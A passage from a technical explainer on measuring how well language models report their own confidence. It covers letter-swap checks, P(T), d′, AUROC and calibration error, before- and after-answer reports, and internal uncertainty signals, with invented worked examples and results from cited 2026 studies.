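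To detect a preference for one letter, the experimenter can ask every question again with the meanings swapped, so that T means the answer will be wrong and F means it will be right. A model that responds only to the meaning should change its letter every time. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| Usual meaning | Swapped meaning | Questions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---:|---|
| T | F | 46 | Confident both times |
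| F | T | 12 | Not confident both times |
| T | T | 38 | Same letter, opposite meaning |
| F | F | 4 | Same letter, opposite meaning |

The model appears confident about 84 questions with the usual wording but only 50 with the swapped wording. If the 42 contradictory pairs were random slips, about half would be T both times and half F both times. Instead, 38 were T both times and 4 were F both times, which points to a preference for T. Averaging the two versions gives 67 confident replies and cancels the preference, as long as it is equally strong in both.

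Another possible explanation is that the model sometimes overlooked the swap and went on using T for "correct". The question about the slip of paper can help separate the two explanations, because a model that overlooked the swap would write F both times, while a model biased toward T would tend to write T both times. The swap can't detect overconfidence, because a model that is confident in every answer will write T and then F for every question.

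The same idea works for signals inside a model. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a signal in Qwen3-8B that was stronger for "yes" than for "no" when the model was asked whether an answer was correct, and stronger for "no" when it was asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the signal wasn't simply a marker of agreement.

The remaining check is to reword the question without changing its meaning. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues did this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), testing DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in September 2026. They drew 100 questions from TriviaQA and dropped one because its answer was disputed. They kept each model's answers fixed and compared its original confidence ratings with ratings from two equivalent prompts. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The other asked for the probability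 that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one.

The new wordings changed confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, depending on the model and the prompt. If a program had accepted answers rated at 0.8 or above, between 4% and 9% of its decisions would have changed. Neither wording was better for both models. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927, but each model made fewer than ten errors, so these differences could easily be chance. Sonnet ran at its provider's default temperature, so some of the change in its confidence may be ordinary variation between runs. An experimenter can measure that variation by sending the original wording twice, as the *Darmok* experiments did.

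The models gave these reports after answering, so they were rating the same visible answer each time. When a model reports its confidence before answering, a new wording can also change which answer it is about to give, so the effect of wording could well be larger.

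## Reading and scoring the replies

After running the prompts, an experimenter has a letter for each question and a record of whether the answer was right. The letters leave out much of what the model computed, so it helps to recover the probabilities the model assigned to each possible letter before scoring.

### Computing P(T)

In symbols, if $p_T$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities of the two replies, then

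$$P(T) = \frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F}.$$

Software usually supplies natural logarithms of the probabilities, so the first step is to convert them back. For example, a log probability of −0.416 corresponds to a probability of 0.66.

The model may also spell the same reply in several ways. Suppose the first token is "T" with probability 0.66, "True" with 0.04, "T" after a space with 0.02, "F" with 0.15 and "False" with 0.03. The T forms add up to 0.72 and the F forms to 0.18, so P(T) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.80.

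Some researchers use only the most probable form on each side, as *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) does for the words "True" and "False". In this example, that gives 0.66 / 0.81 ≈ 0.81, which is close to the result from summing the forms. But if "T" and "True" each had a probability of 0.30 and "F" had 0.35, summing would give 0.63 and the single-form method 0.46. Summing is better in that case, because the model would reply with some form of T more often than with F.

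The first token can be a poor guide to the whole reply. In some languages the word for "true" or "false" takes several tokens, and the first of them may also begin other words. A chat model may open with a phrase such as "I can't judge", which leaves little probability for either letter. A P(T) of 0.80 means little if the probabilities of T and F were only 0.04 and 0.01. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes replies in which neither word is among the most probable tokens. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often badly misrepresented the answers chat models went on to write. An experimenter should therefore record $p_T + p_F$ for every question and read a sample of full replies.

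### Estimating P(T) by repeated sampling

Many providers withhold token probabilities. A user on OpenAI's developer forum who requested them for GPT-5 models reported the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*).

The alternative is to send the same prompt many times and count the letters. If 14 of 20 replies are T, the estimate $\hat p$ is 0.70. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between sets of $n$ replies, is

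$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20}} \approx 0.10.$$

The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.85. Halving the standard error would take 80 replies.

A model that writes T 20 times in a row might still sometimes write F. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about words that a model fails to produce in 20 samples. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the probability that the model produces such a word on each attempt could still be as high as about 14%. By the same calculation, P(T) could be as low as 0.86 after 20 Ts.

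A rough estimate may still be good enough for scoring, because errors on individual questions partly average out. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used ten samples per question to estimate probabilities that providers withheld. Using 20 samples did not meaningfully improve calibration for the one model checked.

The sampling settings matter more, because the share of Ts estimates P(T) only at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded. At a temperature of 0.5, a model with a P(T) of 0.70 would write T about 84% of the time, and at zero it would write T every time. A setting called top-p excludes the least probable tokens. At a top-p of 0.7, which was Claude's default when Tian and colleagues ran their tests, a T with a probability of 0.72 would be the only token left.

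### What P(T) does not measure

A high P(T) means that the model is likely to write T. It doesn't follow that the answer is likely to be right. A model might have a P(T) of 0.98 on every question in a set and answer only 60% of them correctly.

P(T) would differ from the success rate even in a model that could predict its own success rate perfectly. Under the template in the previous section, the model should write T if its answer is more likely than not to be correct. Its P(T) should therefore be 1 if its success rate is 0.7, and 0 if the rate is 0.4.

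To turn P(T) into a chance of being right, the experimenter needs questions with known answers. If the model correctly answers 60% of the questions where P(T) is near 0.9, then a P(T) of 0.9 should be read as a 60% chance of being right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, applies this rule to a similar measure, the probability a model assigns to knowing an answer. Moon averages this probability over both orders of the two options and does not treat it as a probability of being correct until it has been converted in this way.

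The conversion may not carry over to other questions. Moon also fitted a conversion for models' judgements of finished answers on TriviaQA, then applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions. When the models answered only above 75% confidence, they scored worse than if they had declined every question.

### Why agreement is a poor score

The most obvious score is how often the letters agree with the results (T with a right answer or F with a wrong one), but it can be high even when the model doesn't distinguish between questions. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly can reach 90% agreement by writing T every time.

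Here are invented results for a model that does distinguish between them:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model wrote T | 60 | 10 |
| Model wrote F | 15 | 15 |

The letter agreed with the result on 75 of the 100 questions. Writing T every time would have agreed just as often, since 75 answers were right. However, 86% of the answers after a T were right, compared with 50% after an F, so the letters helped predict which answers would be right.

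*AwarenessBench* (2026) still scores yes-or-no replies by agreement. It asks models 453 expert-level questions and then, in a separate turn, whether they were able to answer correctly. A model that usually fails questions this hard could score well by always saying no.

### Hit rate, false alarm rate and d′

A better approach is to look at right and wrong answers separately. The hit rate $H$ is the share of right answers that had a T, and the false alarm rate $F_A$ is the share of wrong answers that had a T. For the table above,

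$$H = \frac{60}{60+15} = 0.80, \qquad F_A = \frac{10}{10+15} = 0.40.$$

A model that always writes T has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1. The letters discriminate only if the hit rate is higher than the false alarm rate.

The gap between the two rates still depends on how readily the model writes T. To correct for this, d′ uses a simple picture of how the model chooses its letter. Each question produces some level of confidence, and the model writes T if that level exceeds a cutoff. The confidence levels for right answers form one bell curve and those for wrong answers form another, with the same width. Moving the cutoff changes both rates but leaves the curves where they are. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

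$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F_A).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for a share of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about −1 for 0.16. In the example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)$ is 0.84 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.40)$ is −0.25, so d′ is 1.09. A model with the same curves and a lower cutoff might have a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 71%, which also gives a d′ of 1.09.

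Psychologists often prefer a related measure, meta-d′, which accounts for how good the subject is at the task itself. Park and colleagues decided against using it on trivia questions because it requires questions with two possible answers.

The formula breaks down if either rate is exactly 0 or 1, because $\Phi^{-1}$ is then infinite. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a case to the hits and to the false alarms and one case to each total. But suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and writes T for all of them. The corrected rates are 90.5/91 and 10.5/11, which give a d′ of 0.85 even though the letters contain no information. This happens because the correction moves the smaller group's rate further from 1. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of a related problem in one of its experiments, where every model's hit rate was at the ceiling,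 so differences in d′ reflected only false alarms. Anyone who reports d′ should give both rates with it.

### AUROC

Discrimination can also be measured without choosing a cutoff, provided that the experimenter has P(T) or some other graded rating. In the formula for AUROC, a tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}),$$

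where $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the confidence values for a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one.

Suppose three right answers had P(T) values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones had 0.6 and 0.3. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs, and the right answer has the higher value in five of them, so AUROC is 0.83. If the experimenter had seen only the letters, T for values above 0.5 and F for the rest, the right answers would have T, T and F and the wrong ones T and F. Three of the six pairs would then be ties, and AUROC would drop to 0.58.

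Xia and colleagues gave six open models the definitions of 2,406 English and Chinese words. Before a model tried to name a word, they asked whether it could pick the word out of four options. The probability of "Yes" predicted better than chance whether the model would name the word, but the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100 did not. They asked the models about recognising the word but tested them on producing it, which may have weakened both signals.

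### Calibration and ECE

A model can discriminate well and still state confidence levels that are much too high or too low. Its confidence is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives confidence $p$, a share $p$ are right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

ECE measures how far a model falls short of this. The experimenter sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. With $n$ answers and $n_m$ of them in group $m$,

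$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|.$$

Suppose a model gives these ratings:

| Questions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.115. The result depends partly on how the experimenter chooses the groups.

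A low ECE does not show that the ratings are useful. As Finlay and colleagues point out, a model that states its average accuracy as its confidence on every question looks well calibrated, but its ratings do not indicate which answers are wrong. If it is right 90% of the time and always states 0.9, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5.

Ratings can also be poorly calibrated but still separate right answers from wrong ones. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash judge its own finished answers as true or false. The average probability of "true" was 0.776, although 90.9% of the answers were right, and ECE was 0.133. A user who took the probabilities literally would have trusted the model too little. But right answers usually got higher probabilities than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.92. This kind of miscalibration can be corrected with questions whose answers are known, but no conversion can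 make ratings discriminate if they don't already.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. The model that always states 0.9 and is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. A model that gave 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would score 0.

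### Results for untrained models

The February 2026 yes-or-no experiment by Park and colleagues shows how much the choice of score can matter. For each TriviaQA question, the model gave its answer in one conversation and its yes or no in another. The instructions were to reply yes only if sure and no if uncertain.

Out of every 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said yes to 822 and answered 786 of those correctly. It also answered 146 of the other 178 correctly, despite having said no. That makes 932 right answers and 68 wrong ones. Its hit rate was 786/932, or 84%, and its false alarm rate was 36/68, or 53%. Then

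$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(0.84) - \Phi^{-1}(0.53) \approx 0.95,$$

using the unrounded rates.

GPT 5.2 said yes to 926 questions and answered about 812 of them correctly. It said no to 74 and answered 40 of those correctly. It had therefore said yes to 812 of the 852 questions it got right, a hit rate of 95%, and to 114 of the 148 it got wrong, a false alarm rate of 77%. These rates correspond to z-scores of 1.68 and 0.74, and d′ is the difference between them, 0.94.

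The two models were therefore about equally good at telling the questions they would get right from those they would get wrong, but GPT 5.2 said yes much more readily. Claude's 146 unnecessary refusals might mean that it underestimated itself or that it interpreted "sure" more strictly, but d′ doesn't show which.

The next table gives the results for the untrained models in the main experiment. The hit and false alarm rates are calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows the agreement a model would have reached by always replying yes or always replying no, whichever gave higher agreement.

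| Model | Answers right | Said yes | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Agreement | Same reply every time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 | 82% | 93% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 93% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 36% | 48% | 24% | 0.64 | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 18% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 | 63% | 64% |
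| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 54% | 58% | 50% | 0.20 | 53% | 57% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 54% | 15% | 17% | 12% | 0.20 | 50% | 54% |
| Gemma3 4B | 47% | 19% | 20% | 19% | 0.04 | 53% | 53.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement of any model but the lowest d′ of the three commercial ones. It replied yes on almost every question, including 88% of those it got wrong. Only Qwen2.5 7B had higher agreement than it would have had by giving the same reply every time.

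The small open models had little idea of which questions they would get right, at least as far as their yes-or-no replies showed. Gemma3 4B said yes before 20% of its right answers and 19% of its wrong ones. A larger model from an additional test, Qwen2.5 14B, had a d′ of 0.90, close to the best commercial models. It was very reluctant to say yes, with a hit rate of about 44% and a false alarm rate of about 15%, judging by its accuracy and agreement. Its agreement was only 57%. (Park and colleagues also trained several of the small models to report better, with substantial gains.)

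In some of these models, the probabilities of yes and no contained more information than the replies. If the bell-curve picture holds, AUROC should be $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. For Qwen2.5 7B, this predicts 0.67, and the measured value was 0.68. The printed replies made two other models look less discerning than they were. Qwen2.5 1.5B had a predicted value of 0.56 but a measured value of 0.67, and the older Qwen1.5 14B had a predicted value of 0.56 but a measured value of 0.65.

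Strong models make few errors, so small differences in their d′ call for caution. On a test of 1,000 questions, Claude would get only 68 questions wrong, and the standard error of d′ would be about 0.16 for Claude and 0.21 for Gemini. A test of that size could not reliably separate a d′ of 0.68 from one of 0.95.

### Readiness to say yes depends on the prompt

The share of yes replies is a poor measure of how much a model knows. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts in a controlled set, but claimed to know only 38% when it had to say with each choice whether it knew or was guessing. When the prompt told it to answer as if on a date before the outcome, its claims of knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed. The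 model made these claims along with its multiple-choice answers, not in advance, but they show that a model's readiness to claim knowledge can change greatly while its knowledge stays the same.

Moon's results suggest that a stated threshold may do little to control that readiness. Moon told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded some level, and to abstain otherwise. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it fell by less than one percentage point. A T may therefore mean much the same whether the prompt asks for 50% or 90% confidence, at least in models of this size. The experimenter has to check by measuring how often the answers after a T are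 right.

### Newer models

The closest results for newer models come from the percentages that Kale had models give in advance. On trivia, GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.57 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.66, with margins of error of about 0.05 and 0.06. Under the bell-curve assumption, these correspond to d′ values of about 0.24 and 0.57, well below the 0.94 and 0.95 of their predecessors in the yes-or-no experiment.

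This doesn't show that the newer models are worse at judging themselves, because the two experiments used different prompts and grading methods, and a percentage that clusters on a few values can hide differences between questions. But there is no sign of improvement either. Calibration differed more clearly between the two models, with an ECE of 0.195 for GPT-5.4 and 0.071 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

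*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but does not use advance yes-or-no reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an AUROC of 0.77 and GPT-5.4 had 0.65. GPT-5.4's score ranged from 0.54 in one subject area to 0.82 in another, so a single figure for a model can hide areas where its confidence barely predicts whether its answers are correct.

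## What changes when the model is asked after it has answered

GPT-5.4's advance confidence reports on trivia have a low AUROC of 0.57, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the model would do better once it could see its answer. An experimenter can test this by asking for confidence twice on each question. The model first reports its confidence from the question alone, then answers, and then reports its confidence again when given both the question and its answer.

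AUROC and ECE depend partly on which questions are in the set and how many of them the model gets right. Both reports are about the same answers, so these don't change between them, and any difference in score must come from the reports themselves or from chance.

### Two commercial models

Kale used this design in the October 2026 experiment with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment included 750 TriviaQA questions, 500 mathematics problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. In the last prompt, Kale told the model that it had answered the problem, showed it the answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

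| Model | Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.567 ± 0.053 | 0.606 ± 0.051 | 0.195 ± 0.027 | 0.194 ± 0.021 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.719 ± 0.047 | 0.751 ± 0.048 | 0.381 ± 0.041 | 0.315 ± 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.679 ± 0.055 | 0.690 ± 0.049 | 0.483 ± 0.039 | 0.286 ± 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.656 ± 0.055 | 0.703 ± 0.046 | 0.071 ± 0.023 | 0.077 ± 0.024 |
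| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.500 ± 0.092 | 0.791 ± 0.085 | 0.188 ± 0.061 | 0.108 ± 0.064 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.767 ± 0.057 | 0.695 ± 0.049 | 0.341 ± 0.051 | 0.472 ± 0.053 |

Seeing the answer raised AUROC in five of the six comparisons, but most of the gains were small. On trivia, GPT-5.4 gained 0.039 and Claude gained 0.047. If the two scores in each pair were independent, the margin of error on each of these gains would be about 0.07. The true margin is probably narrower because both scores are based on the same answers, but the trivia gains could still be due to chance.

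On mathematics, Claude's confidence reports were no better than guessing when it made them before answering, but when it made them afterward, it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 79% of the time.

On logic puzzles, Claude's later reports were worse. Kale suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty. But the drop in AUROC is only about as large as its margin of error, and the evidence on calibration conflicts. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, July 2026) gives the same AUROCs for these two models as the October paper, presumably from the same runs. But the October paper puts Claude's later ECE on logic at 0.472, while the July paper puts it at 0.27, which would be an improvement on the earlier 0.34.

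Kale set the temperature to zero, so random sampling hardly limits the advance reports here. But each reply also had a limit of 450 tokens, which the prompt for the advance report didn't mention, and this may have affected the results for mathematics and logic. If a solution hit the limit before reaching a result, the advance report would look overconfident, while the later report could be low just because the unfinished solution was in the model's context. This might explain some of Claude's gain on mathematics.

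### Local knowledge and invented answers

Kale also wanted to know how the two reports compare on facts that models have rarely read about. Native speakers of Marathi, a language of western India, wrote 201 questions about events in local news. One asks which city the politician Bachchu Kadu toured in 2023, and the reference answer is Solapur. (A politician may well tour several cities in a year, so some of these questions could be hard to grade.)

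| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.521 | 0.579 | 0.421 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.558 | 0.616 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

The confidence the models stated after answering was closer to their actual accuracy, but it was still a poor guide to which answers were right. Language doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Kale translated the TriviaQA questions into Marathi, the expected calibration error of the confidence stated before answering rose by only 0.01 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Claude. Kale cautions that the local questions differ from the translated ones in other ways.

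Two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers by whether the error was missing knowledge, flawed reasoning or invented facts. Average confidence was highest for answers with invented facts, at 0.837 before the model answered and 0.758 after. Seeing the answer made the models slightly less sure, but a user would still have seen a confidence of about three in four for wrong answers. The size of the change did not help distinguish the three kinds of error.

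### Open models

The July paper also covers five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, tested on 1,800 questions in each of three areas. This table gives their AUROCs, with averages calculated from the figures for each model.

| Model | Facts before | Facts after | Logic before | Logic after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
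| Qwen3-7B | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

All 15 scores rose, by 0.02 to 0.08. Scores typically varied by about 0.05 between repetitions of the experiment, so no single gain is convincing, but all 15 would be unlikely to rise by chance. Average ECE also fell, from 0.33 to 0.27 on facts, from 0.38 to 0.35 on logic and from 0.33 to 0.29 on mathematics.

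Even when asked after answering, the best of these models reached only 0.71. Asking later helps, but it doesn't make a small model's stated confidence reliable.

### Asking partway through a solution

An experimenter can also ask for confidence partway through an answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to competition mathematics problems. They then showed the model longer and longer openings of each solution and asked, "Can you solve this problem correctly?" At each length, they calculated the probability of "Yes" the same way as P(T).

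The model's replies became firmer and AUROC rose as the model saw more of its solution. The average probability of "Yes" moved towards 1 on problems where its final reply was yes, and towards 0 on problems where its final reply was no.

This AUROC measures how well an early report predicts the model's own last report. It compares problems where the model finally said yes with problems where it finally said no, regardless of whether the solutions were right, so it doesn't show that the model was getting better at judging its work.

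A model could do perfectly on this measure and still know nothing about its errors. Suppose it attempts four problems and ends with these probabilities:

| Problem | Solution | Final probability of "Yes" | Final reply |
|---|---|---:|---|
| A | Right | 0.95 | Yes |
| B | Wrong | 0.95 | Yes |
| C | Right | 0.05 | No |
| D | Wrong | 0.05 | No |

The two problems with a final yes both have higher probabilities than the two with a final no, so the AUROC for predicting the final reply is 1. But the right solutions have the same pair of probabilities as the wrong ones, so the AUROC for predicting correctness is 0.5. The AUROC for predicting the final reply will almost certainly approach 1 by the end, because a probability above one half makes "Yes" the more likely reply.

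A more confident report can be less accurate. In the example from Bigelow and colleagues, the model became certain of its answer only after it had switched from the right actress to the wrong one.

Fu and colleagues did measure accuracy in a separate test, but on a version of the model that they had trained to judge its own answers. On 440 mathematics problems, the AUROC for separating right solutions from wrong ones was 0.60 when the model was given only the question. It was 0.66 with a quarter of the solution, 0.67 with half, 0.74 with three quarters and 0.91 with all of it. The first half of the solution made little difference, and the largest gain came with the last quarter, where a solution usually states its result. The model may have needed a result to check, or many of the errors may have come late.

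### Why checking helps more with some questions

For many mathematics problems, checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. A model asked after it has answered can check its answer and each step of its written solution, neither of which exists beforehand.

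When a model reports its confidence after answering a trivia question, it has only a name or a date to evaluate. To check that David Soul came from Chicago, the model has to use the same memory that produced "Chicago". If that memory is wrong, the check will probably be wrong too.

Recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the claim that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm or reject a proposed cure before they could name the cure themselves. More training closed this gap in most of the models. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

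This suggests seeing the answer helps most with facts a model has half learned. Strong models answer most TriviaQA questions correctly, so they have presumably learned most of these facts well and have little to gain from seeing the answer. A model that has never learned a fact has nothing to compare the answer with, which may be why confidence in invented answers stays high.

A model can also accept two answers that contradict each other. Davidson and colleagues changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. When asked for the fact, the models then gave only the new answer, but they confirmed both the old and new answers as correct.

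Kale's results only partly support the theory that asking after the answer helps more on mathematics than on trivia. Claude's scores fit the theory very well. GPT-5.4 gained about the same AUROC on both, although its calibration improved only on mathematics. The open models gained slightly more on trivia, averaging 0.05 compared with 0.03 on mathematics. Small models may be too weak at mathematics to find their own mistakes.

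### How a finished answer can mislead

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found signs that seeing the finished work can make judgement worse. They gave 100 long programming tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Before each attempt, a copy of the same model read the existing code, without running or changing it, and estimated the chance of success. Afterwards, another copy reviewed the finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

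Estimates made before the work had slightly higher AUROCs than those made after it in all three models: 0.62 compared with 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 compared with 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 compared with 0.51 for Gemini. None of these differences is statistically significant. For GPT, for example, the 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and noted that it might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading the finished code, it raised the estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. When they told reviewers to look for bugs, Claude's AUROC rose to 0.64, matching its score from before the task, but GPT's didn't improve.

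These advance estimates had a big advantage over a single-letter T or F, because the model could explore the code and reason at length before giving a number. They don't show that a T or F would do as well.

Models are more confident in an answer shown as their own than in the same answer shown as the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open models and found that the difference averaged 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for ratings in words. The models rated all four options of each multiple-choice question in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and extra confidence was usually a mistake. Calibration was better when the answer appeared in the user's message, so an experimenter who asks for confidence afterwards can present the answer there.

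### What a better later report does not reveal

When a model's confidence becomes more accurate after it has answered, this is probably because it can now read and check the answer. The improvement is not evidence of how well the model could predict its success beforehand. Similarly, a student who can't predict whether she will solve an equation may still discover that her result is wrong by substituting it back in.

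A small gain from asking afterward is equally hard to interpret, because it might mean either that the model already had nearly all the information the answer would add, or that it judged its answers poorly both times. GPT-5.4's trivia scores, 0.57 before answering and 0.61 after, look more like the second case.

A confidence report made after answering doesn't have to involve self-knowledge. In Kale's experiment, the model received its own answer as text, which any other model could also have read. People who have just done a task also have other cues, such as how easily an answer came to mind. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) assume that chatbots lack such cues. They tested people and older chatbots on tasks that included trivia and a drawing game, and concluded that the chatbots didn't consistently adjust their confidence based on experience.

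An experimenter can test how much of the gain comes from reading the answers by giving the same questions and answers to a second model of similar ability. Suppose the first model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.75 once it sees its answers, and the second model also scores 0.75 on those answers. Reading the answers would then be enough to explain the improvement.

A model's hidden states may still contain useful information about whether it will succeed, even when the confidence it states before answering is a poor guide. Kale found that, in the open models, probes trained on hidden states from before the answer predicted success better than the confidence the models stated at that point.

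## Comparing the report with signals inside the model

A model that writes T and then wrongly answers that red makes a bull charge may still have reported its own state accurately, but grading the answer can't show whether it did. To check whether the letter reflects the model's uncertainty, an experimenter needs a measure of that uncertainty that doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself. The usual choices are the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the agreement among several sampled answers, and a probe on the hidden state just before the answer. Each captures uncertainty only partly, so a report can agree with one and conflict with another.

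### Token probabilities

Token probabilities cost almost nothing to collect, because the model computes them anyway. In a multiple-choice test, the experimenter reads the probabilities of the option letters, rescales them to add up to 1, and takes the share of the option the model chose. A longer answer needs some kind of summary, such as the average entropy of its tokens. If $p_{t,v}$ is the probability of writing token $v$ at position $t$, the entropy at that position is

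$$H_t = -\sum_v p_{t,v} \log p_{t,v}.$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

A model that is certain of a fact may still word it in several ways in free text, each with a fairly low probability. An experimenter who looked only at the probability of one reply would wrongly count a T as overconfident.

Token probabilities can also make a model look too sure. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that models wrote invented citations with lower entropy than real ones. A real citation depends on specific details that the model may have learned only partly, whereas an invented one needs only a plausible author and year. A refusal learned in training, such as "I don't know", also has low entropy, so this measure can't distinguish it from a confident right answer.

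Token probabilities are also mismatched with advance reports, because they describe only the answer the model happened to write, whereas an advance report should reflect the success rate over all the answers it might have written.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Sampling gets around the problem of phrasing. The experimenter draws several answers to the same question and checks how far they agree in meaning. The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy uses more of the information. Zhang and colleagues draw five answers to each open question and have a smaller model sort them into groups with the same meaning. The probability of a group $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the replies in it, and semantic entropy in its basic form is

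$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x).$$

If a model answers "Chicago" with probability 0.7, "Los Angeles" with 0.2 and "New York" with 0.1, its semantic entropy is 0.80. If it always answers "Chicago", even in different words, the entropy is zero.

Semantic entropy is also zero for a model that always answers "red" about the bull. It measures how settled a model is on an answer, so it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. This is a serious weakness for predicting mistakes, but it matters less for checking whether a T was faithful to the model's state, since a model that always answers "red" is settled on that answer.

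The other drawback is that the model must generate many answers, typically 10 to 20 per question according to *No Answer Needed*. Smaller samples can mislead, because a model that gives one answer 80% of the time will give it five times in a row about a third of the time.

### A probe on the state before the answer

A probe needs no answer at all once the experimenter has trained it. It can read the hidden state at the end of the question. The method in *No Answer Needed*, from September 2025, is simple enough to follow by hand:

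1. Give the model a question, preceded by three worked examples, and record its hidden state at the end of the prompt.
2. Let the model answer at temperature zero, and grade the answer.
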